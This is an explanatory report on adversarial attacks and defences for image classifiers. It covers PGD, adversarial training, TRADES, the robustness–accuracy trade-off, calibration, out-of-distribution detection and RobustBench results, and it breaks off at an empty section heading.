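# Defences against adversarial examples and their effect on clean accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection

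## What is measured, and how the defences work

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Engineers train the network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until it gives high probability to the correct labels for a large set of training pictures. Trained networks label new pictures of the same kind accurately, but a small, deliberate change to the pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, can make them return the wrong label. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

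Researchers usually judge a defence by the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. A defence can also change the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images and its confidence in its answers, which people use to make decisions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of automated diagnosis, where a human doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. If a defence makes confidence unrelated to whether the diagnosis is correct, low confidence no longer identifies the cases a doctor should take over, even if the network remains accurate.

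### Attacks

A perturbation limit, written epsilon (ε), caps how much an attacker may change an image. The l-infinity measure limits the largest change in any single pixel value, and the l2 measure limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Researchers choose limits small enough that the true label should stay the same. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual l-infinity limit is 8/255, so each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

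Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives low probability to the correct label $y$ of the image $x$. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

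Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update rule is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size and $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps. The attacker starts from a random point within the allowed range, computes the gradient there and moves each pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel outside the range back to its edge, and the attacker repeats the process from the new point.

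This procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted change. To see how much it misses, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated and far worse perturbations could exist.

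### Defences

Adversarial training is the defence with the longest record of surviving attack. Its objective puts the attack inside the training problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that does the most damage (the maximum inside the brackets), and the trainer looks for weights that limit the damage from even that change (the minimum outside). In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of pictures with PGD using the network's current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per picture, so every weight update required several extra gradient computations.

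The strength of the attack used in training affects how robust the network becomes. A network trained with the one-step FGSM at large perturbation limits overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

Two other families of defence change the training objective less or not at all. Purification removes possible adversarial noise from an image before the classifier receives it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) does this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise, and takes the majority vote, as *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. With Gaussian noise, the vote has a provable l2 guarantee, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) says the noise level controls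 the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that this gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. Certified methods such as randomised smoothing give a lower bound.

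Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so a figure means little without a named attack and perturbation limit. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With perturbations limited to 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Weak tests can overstate robustness by far more than that. Croce and colleagues maintain a public ranking of defences and test each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. For one published defence, the original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and thirty restarts of the gradient-free attack reduced it to 7.4%. A common reason for such gaps is gradient masking, where a defence or a faulty test hides the gradients an attack needs, so a weak model looks robust.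 The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence.

The ranking excludes classifiers with random components, because random predictions make standard attacks much less effective without necessarily making the model safer. This excludes several methods relevant to this report, including Bayesian networks that sample their weights at prediction time. A fair attack on these methods targets the prediction averaged over many random draws, and readers have to check whether each experiment used such an attack.

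### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it picks. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, a perfectly calibrated classifier gets 80 right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

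where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A finite test set cannot settle this for every value of $p$, so the usual measure sorts predictions into groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) divides the confidence scale into $M$ equal intervals, often 15, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

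where $B_m$ is the group of predictions whose confidence falls in interval $m$, acc is the accuracy within the group, conf is its average confidence and $n$ is the total number of predictions. In the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, ECE typically lay between 4% and 10%. The measure has known weaknesses. Its value can shift with the choice of intervals, and it drops the sign of the gap, so a timid classifier and an overconfident one can have the same ECE.

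Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum, or more often the average, of $-\log \hat{\pi}(y_i \mid x_i)$ over the test set, where $\hat{\pi}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the true label. Lower is better, and confident wrong answers raise it sharply. Expected NLL is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. NLL therefore reflects both accuracy and calibration, so it is useful alongside ECE but is a poor substitute for it.

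Temperature scaling is a cheap repair for poor calibration. A network first computes one raw number per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Ordinary prediction uses $T = 1$. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The engineer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. The largest logit stays the largest at any temperature, so the predicted label and accuracy don't change. By adjusting only $T$, Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

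A large ECE may reflect only a uniform bias towards high or low confidence, which temperature scaling can remove using some held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares models both with and without temperature scaling because this bias can hide trends between models. Poor calibration in a defence is a much bigger problem if it remains after scaling.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

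Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that do not come from the kind of data the model was trained on. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles might be given a photograph of a house number. None of its labels is correct for that image, but it will still return one. A detector computes an uncertainty score for each input and flags inputs whose score is above a threshold.

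The simplest score uses the highest class probability and treats a low value as a warning. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established it as the baseline for later work. Predictive entropy, the other common score, takes all the class probabilities into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has the same share.

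The standard summary of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar input, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A value below 50% means that the detector tends to give the familiar input the higher score.

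*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects earlier results for ordinary softmax confidence, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, as the unfamiliar data. Three papers report AUROCs of 89.9%, 90.6% and 91.8%. A difference of a point or two between defences is therefore no larger than the spread between different groups' results for the same baseline.

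Some experiments instead report selective accuracy, which is accuracy on the inputs left after rejecting the most uncertain ones. Averaging it over all rejection rates gives a single figure. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) uses this average on test sets where half the inputs are unfamiliar and therefore always count as errors. It gives the best possible value as 87.5% and the worst as 12.5%, with 50% for random rejection. Those limits treat the curve of accuracy against rejection rate as a straight line. If a perfect detector rejects a share $r$ of the inputs, up to one half, accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$. Averaging the exact curve gives limits of about 84.7% and 15.3%, so a score of about 15% on such a test is already complete failure.

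### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead. The modeller begins with a prior distribution and updates it on the training data $D$ to obtain the posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$, which favours weights that explain the data well. To classify an input $x$, the network averages the predictions of all these possible weights. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, give the average and its practical approximation:

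$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \theta_i)$$

where the $\theta_i$ are $N$ sets of weights drawn at random from the posterior.

The average allows a finer account of uncertainty than a single network can offer. Feng and colleagues split the entropy of the averaged prediction as follows:

$$\underbrace{H\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\right)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\right]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{model}}$$

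Data (aleatoric) uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions and represents ambiguity in the image itself. Model (epistemic) uncertainty is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much the sampled networks disagree.

Suppose two sampled networks both give a blurred picture 50% for cat and 50% for dog. The total entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and all of it is data uncertainty. Now suppose one network gives 99% for cat and the other 99% for dog. The average is still 50% each, so the total is still 0.69, but only 0.06 of it is data uncertainty and 0.64 is disagreement between the networks (the parts are rounded). In principle, this disagreement should grow on inputs far from the training data, so many researchers expected BNNs to be good at OOD detection and perhaps at resisting attacks too.

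Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so every BNN in practice relies on an approximation.

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples that approach the exact posterior if the procedure runs long enough, but according to Feng and colleagues it is in practice limited to networks with a few hundred thousand weights.
- Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, commonly one independent Gaussian per weight, and finds the member closest to the posterior.
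- Dropout sampling switches off randomly chosen units at prediction time, repeats this many times and averages the results.
- SWAG, the method of Maddox and colleagues, records the weights that a network passes through late in ordinary training, fits a Gaussian distribution to them and draws new weights from it.

These approximations can differ considerably in quality, so a poor result for one of them does not necessarily apply to Bayesian averaging in general.

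### Three separate questions

Good calibration does not imply good OOD detection. Suppose a two-class classifier is right 80% of the time and gives a confidence of 55% for every input. All its predictions fall in one group, with accuracy 80% and confidence 55%, so its ECE is 25 points. Temperature scaling with a temperature of about 0.14 raises every confidence from 55% to 80%, which reduces the ECE to zero and the average NLL from 0.64 to 0.50. But the classifier now gives 80% for every input, including those unlike anything in its training data. A constant score cannot rank inputs, so the OOD AUROC stays at 50%.

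A classifier can also be poorly calibrated and still separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly. If the original classifier gave 55% for every familiar input and 52% for every unfamiliar one, its ECE would still be 25 points, but its AUROC would be 100%. Real networks can come close to this pattern. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%, far too high for images that contain no digits. But its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 90%.

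Whether confidence matches accuracy on new images from the same source as the training set is therefore a separate question. Good calibration on those images does not extend far beyond that source. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) reports that temperature scaling reduced ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 0.015 to 0.003, with accuracy unchanged at 96.2%. On artificially corrupted versions of those images, ECE fell only from 0.148 to 0.107.

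OOD detection on unaltered inputs is measured by whether unfamiliar pictures tend to get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones. Catching the classifier's mistakes on familiar pictures is a separate task, and *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) finds that methods built for OOD detection are poorly suited to it. Researchers have often studied calibration and detection in separate papers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues for evaluating OOD detection, uncertainty estimates and robust prediction together, since a model can do well on one and fail on another.

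An attacker can defeat OOD detection by perturbing an unfamiliar image until the classifier is confident about it, or a familiar one until the classifier is uncertain. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, defines a robust detector as one whose output stays correct for every perturbation within the limit. Because the attack follows the gradient of the detector's score rather than that of the classification loss, a network can have high robust accuracy and still have a detector that is easy to fool.

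The damage can be severe. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) reports these AUROCs, in per cent, for a detector that uses predictive entropy:

| Familiar data | No attack | Familiar inputs attacked | OOD inputs attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.88 | 47.42 | 13.77 | 2.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.87 | 36.86 | 14.38 | 2.21 |

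Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 detector ranks about 90% of pairs correctly. Attacking both kinds of input reduces this to less than 3%, far worse than guessing. Results also depend a good deal on which inputs are attacked, so two papers that both report "robust" detection may have run different tests.

Adversarial training of the classifier may not protect the detector as well. *HALO* (2025) tests this on a two-dimensional toy problem, with two regions for the familiar classes and two for outlier exposure, which means training the model to be uncertain on a set of unfamiliar inputs. The regions are far enough apart that a perfect solution exists, robust in both classification and detection. The results suggest that adversarial training for classification alone does not find this solution, and that training must include attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The toy problem does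 not show how far classification-only training falls short on real photographs.

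## Adversarial training and the loss of clean accuracy

A network trained to resist attacks usually gets worse at labelling ordinary pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured this loss on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it fell to 89.6% at an l-infinity limit of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. In return, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from zero to 41.9%.

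Filling half of each training batch with unaltered pictures helped clean accuracy at a limit of 8/255 recover to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.6%. The size of the loss also depends on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 97.4%, even at a limit of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With very small MNIST training sets, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, but the benefit faded and then reversed as the training set grew.

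### A task where the two goals conflict

Tsipras and colleagues suspected that no training method could avoid the loss entirely, and they constructed a task for which they could prove it. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

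The first feature agrees with the label most of the time, say with probability $p = 0.95$. Each of the other $d$ features follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label.

When $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. Averaging 10,000 independent features reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01, while the mean stays 0.03 on the correct side of zero, which is now three standard deviations. A classifier that ignores $x_1$ and uses the sign of this average is therefore correct 99.87% of the time.

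Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. This is tiny compared with the noise in any single feature, but the attacker moves all the weak features in the same direction, so averaging does not cancel the change. The centre of the average moves from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. The first feature takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

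A cleverer combination of the features does not escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has clean accuracy of at least $1-q$ on this task, then against an attacker with a limit of $2\eta$ or more

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\, q$$

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, and the classifier that uses only $x_1$ attains it.

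The proof works because an attacked input looks exactly like a clean input with the opposite label. Let $A$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where $x_1$ agrees with the label, and $B$ its error rate where $x_1$ disagrees. Clean error is then $pA + (1-p)B$. Suppose $x_1$ agrees with the label and the attacker reverses the weak features. The result has the same distribution as a clean input of the other class whose $x_1$ disagrees with its label. The classifier therefore gives the original label only when it would misclassify that clean input, which happens at rate $B$. The same reasoning gives rate $A$ when $x_1$ disagrees, so robust accuracy under this attack is $pB + (1-p)A$. Since $p$ is at least one half, robust accuracy is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error.

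In the 99% accuracy case, the first feature is misleading in 5% of inputs. The classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so when the weak features disagree with $x_1$, it must follow the weak features at least 80% of the time. The attacker creates this same disagreement by perturbing the input.

More data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. The training method does affect whether a classifier favours clean or robust accuracy. For a standard type of linear classifier, with $\eta$ at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p$ at most 0.975, ordinary training provably gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives an accuracy of $p$ on both.

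The theorem shows that such tasks exist. Whether photographs resemble them is an empirical question, and Tsipras and colleagues offer modest evidence that they do. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish the digits five and seven. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. This matches the constructed task, but a linear classifier of two digits is much simpler than a deep network that classifies photographs.

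### TRADES: choosing a point on the trade-off

An engineer who accepts some loss of clean accuracy still has to decide how much. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed a form of adversarial training called TRADES that makes the choice explicit. It starts from an identity:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

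For a classifier $f$, robust error, $R_{\text{rob}}$, is 100% minus robust accuracy, and clean error, $R_{\text{nat}}$, is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error, $R_{\text{bdy}}$, is the percentage of inputs that $f$ labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an allowed change can move them across it.

Clean error and robust error can be far apart. For example, if the line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels, a classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that labels every point "positive" has no boundary, so its robust error equals its clean error of 50%.

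Neither error can be minimised directly, so TRADES replaces them with smooth substitutes:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{x'} \mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x')) \right]$$

The first term of the TRADES loss compares the prediction on the unaltered picture $x$ with the label. The second penalises any difference between that prediction and the one on an attacked copy $x'$, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training pictures. To make $x'$, the attack searches for the change that moves the prediction furthest. It starts from a slightly noisy copy of $x$ because the gradient of the difference is zero at $x$ itself. Mądry and colleagues instead train the network only to give attacked pictures their correct label.

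The weight $1/\lambda$ controls how much a stable prediction counts relative to a correct one. Zhang and colleagues varied it for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack:

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

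The trade-off is more favourable in the first part of the range. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and increases robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and increases robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range.

With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under a similar 20-step attack. TRADES had a higher clean error (15.1% against 12.7%) but a lower boundary error, which is the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under the attack (28.3% against 40.3%).

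The identity holds for every classifier, including a perfect one with both terms at zero, so it doesn't show that robustness must reduce accuracy, although it is sometimes taken to. The table doesn't show this either, because it describes only what one method achieved with one network and one training set.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They measured the l-infinity distance from each picture to the nearest training picture with a different label. In CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance was 0.212 between training pictures and 0.220 between a test picture and a training picture, both far larger than the attacker's limit of 0.031. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after the removal of three duplicate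 or very noisy examples, which is still more than twice the attacker's limit.

If pictures from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against changes of up to $r$. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. A changed picture is at most $r$ from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least $r$ from every other. For CIFAR-10, the measured distances would allow an $r$ of 0.106, over three times the usual limit on the size of changes.

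The task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition. Its two classes overlap because normal distributions extend without limit. The impossibility result also requires an attacker who can move each weak feature by the full distance between the class centres. Yang and colleagues concluded that the task is a poor model of real images.

Their measurements are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The proof concerns every picture that a class could contain, but the distances were measured on finite collections. A finite sample from the constructed task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, any two examples with different labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker needs to change features by only 0.06. Yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on fresh examples from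 that task. Separation within a sample guarantees only that someone who knows all the labels can build a classifier that is accurate and robust on that sample.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They expect near-identical pictures from different classes to be too rare to appear in test sets. That is plausible for curated photographs, and it rules out one simple explanation for the loss of clean accuracy, that CIFAR-10 contains many pictures an attacker could turn into a known picture of another class.

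Their own experiments suggest that the difficulty lies instead in generalisation, because much of the robustness their network learned on its training pictures did not carry over to new ones. The network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training pictures but only 83.5% of unaltered test pictures. Under a ten-step PGD attack, it classified about 93% of training pictures and 43.5% of test pictures correctly.

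Dropout, used during training to discourage memorisation, raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 3 from 85.6% to 86.4% and its robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. Ordinary training reached 93.8% clean accuracy on the same data. Nobody had therefore yet trained a classifier that confirmed the claim that high clean accuracy and robustness are achievable together.

### Too little data

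A failure to generalise suggests a shortage of data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) start by observing that people can't see adversarial changes, so a human viewer is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, pointing out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. If so, a network deprived of those features would lose accuracy.

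Raghunathan and colleagues showed that clean accuracy can fall even when a perfect robust classifier exists and every training example is correctly labelled. Their simplest case is a linear model whose true weights are, say, $(1, 0, \theta_3)$. The first training example determines the third weight but gives no information about the other two, so many settings of those two fit the data. The training procedure picks the smallest, which is $(0, 0)$.

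Adding a second correct example, with input $(1, 1, 0)$, shows that the first two weights add up to 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are $(0.5, 0.5)$. The estimate of the first weight has improved, but the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong by 0.5. If the second feature has ten times the variance of the first in ordinary data, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The correct example made the model worse because there were too few examples to determine all the weights, and the preference for small weights led to a poor estimate of the second. This harm disappears when there are enough examples to determine every weight.

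On this account, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. In the MNIST experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, however, clean accuracy suffered only once there was plenty of data. Neither trend is a reliable guide to what would happen with unlimited data.

Unlabelled pictures are much easier to obtain than labelled ones, and robust self-training makes use of them. It first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures, then trains a robust classifier, using a large unlabelled set to keep its predictions close to those of the ordinary one. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the trade-off for linear regression without noise in the labels, with clean error no higher than under ordinary training and robust error equally low. On CIFAR-10, unlabelled pictures improved both clean and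 robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled set, with the largest gains for small sets. These gains do not imply that the robust network matches the clean accuracy of an ordinary one, and the linear proof does not extend to deep networks.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

These claims are hard to compare across papers that use different attacks. RobustBench, the public ranking run by Croce and colleagues, tests every entry in the same way. Its l-infinity attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It excludes classifiers that have random components, have gradients that are mostly zero, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks often fail on them for reasons unrelated to robustness.

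Each of AutoAttack's four attacks runs only on the pictures that survived the previous ones:

1. PGD with step sizes that adjust automatically, using the ordinary classification loss.
2. The same procedure with a loss based on ratios of differences between logits, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant does not weaken it.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
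4. Square Attack, the gradient-free one, which uses only the classifier's outputs.

AutoAttack doesn't need tuning for each model, so a defender has less room to report a weak test. RobustBench's maintainers also run the evaluation themselves. Accuracy under AutoAttack is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy under any other known attack. In its April 2026 ranking, MeanSparse scores 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a further attack reduces this to 73.1%. Another entry's accuracy falls from 71.3% to 64.2%.

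In the ranking, Croce and colleagues mark entries that use extra training data because it gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. One 2020 project submitted two versions of the same large network, WideResNet-70-16. Without extra data, the network has 85.3% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy, and with it, 91.1% and 65.9%. Both figures rose, so the relation between robustness and clean accuracy is not a simple trade-off.

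Extra data did not remove the loss, though. A smaller WideResNet-28-10 trained robustly with unlabelled photographs has 89.7% clean accuracy, while an ordinarily trained network of the same design has 94.8%. When Croce and colleagues described the benchmark in 2021, the three most robust CIFAR-10 entries had clean accuracies of 92.2%, 91.1% and 88.5%, all below that of the ordinary network.

### The gap as it stands

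Since then, image generators have largely replaced unlabelled photographs as the source of extra data. The top CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026 was a still larger network from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images, which reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, where they also fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training, relating robustness to model size, dataset size and the quality of the synthetic images. They put the best clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 classifier at about 100%, so comparing robust models with the ranking's ordinary network, at 94.8%, understates how much clean accuracy they lose.

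*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported higher figures. Its model is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Trained with TRADES on a mixture of real and synthetic images, the model reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It does not appear in RobustBench's April 2026 ranking, so RobustBench has not independently checked these figures.

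In their smaller experiments, adding synthetic data improved both clean and robust accuracy. A transformer trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine tenths of the training images were synthetic, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Larger models and longer training also helped. A smaller transformer trained for 2,000 epochs had 94.4% clean accuracy and 71.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best result came from a larger one trained for 10,000 epochs.

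The TRADES weight also had a different effect than in the 2019 experiments. With 50 million synthetic images available, raising it from 2 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, as expected, but also slightly reduced robust accuracy, from 71.2% to 70.7%. This supports the view that much of the original trade-off came from limited data, although the result covers only one architecture and a narrow range of weights.

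Zhang and colleagues split robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the difference between clean and robust accuracy. This split shows what has improved. All figures below are percentages for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 94.8 |
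| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.0 | 12.9 | 43.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.9 | 53.1 | 15.1 | 31.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10 with unlabelled photographs | 89.7 | 59.5 | 10.3 | 30.2 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7 | 73.7 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.8 | 75.0 | 4.2 | 20.8 |

The gap in clean accuracy between robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and the best ordinary ones has shrunk to roughly four to six percentage points. Most of the robust classifiers' remaining failures are boundary errors, in which an image is classified correctly until someone attacks it. This happens with about one image in five.

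Some teams recover clean accuracy by combining a robust network with a second network. Two such entries in the ranking reach 95.2% clean accuracy, with robust accuracies of 69.7% and 68.1%. A single WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images reaches 93.3% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy, so the combined networks gain about two points on clean images and lose between one and three under attack.

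The gap is much wider on CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer training images. The top entry on RobustBench in April 2026 has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues report 82.5% clean and 44.1% robust accuracy, gains of 7.3 and 1.4 points.

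## Calibration of adversarially trained classifiers

Newer robust classifiers have recovered much of the clean accuracy that early ones lost, but their confidence is often far too low. Croce and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of the CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench. Networks trained against l-infinity attacks had an average expected calibration error of 21% on clean images, and the worst had 70%, compared with 4% for an ordinarily trained network.

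A year later, *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) drew on the same collection and seemed to find the opposite. Its robust CIFAR-10 models had an average ECE of 19%, against 67% for ordinary ones. The two papers report similar figures for robust models, so they disagree about how badly calibrated ordinary networks are.

### Underconfidence in the RobustBench models

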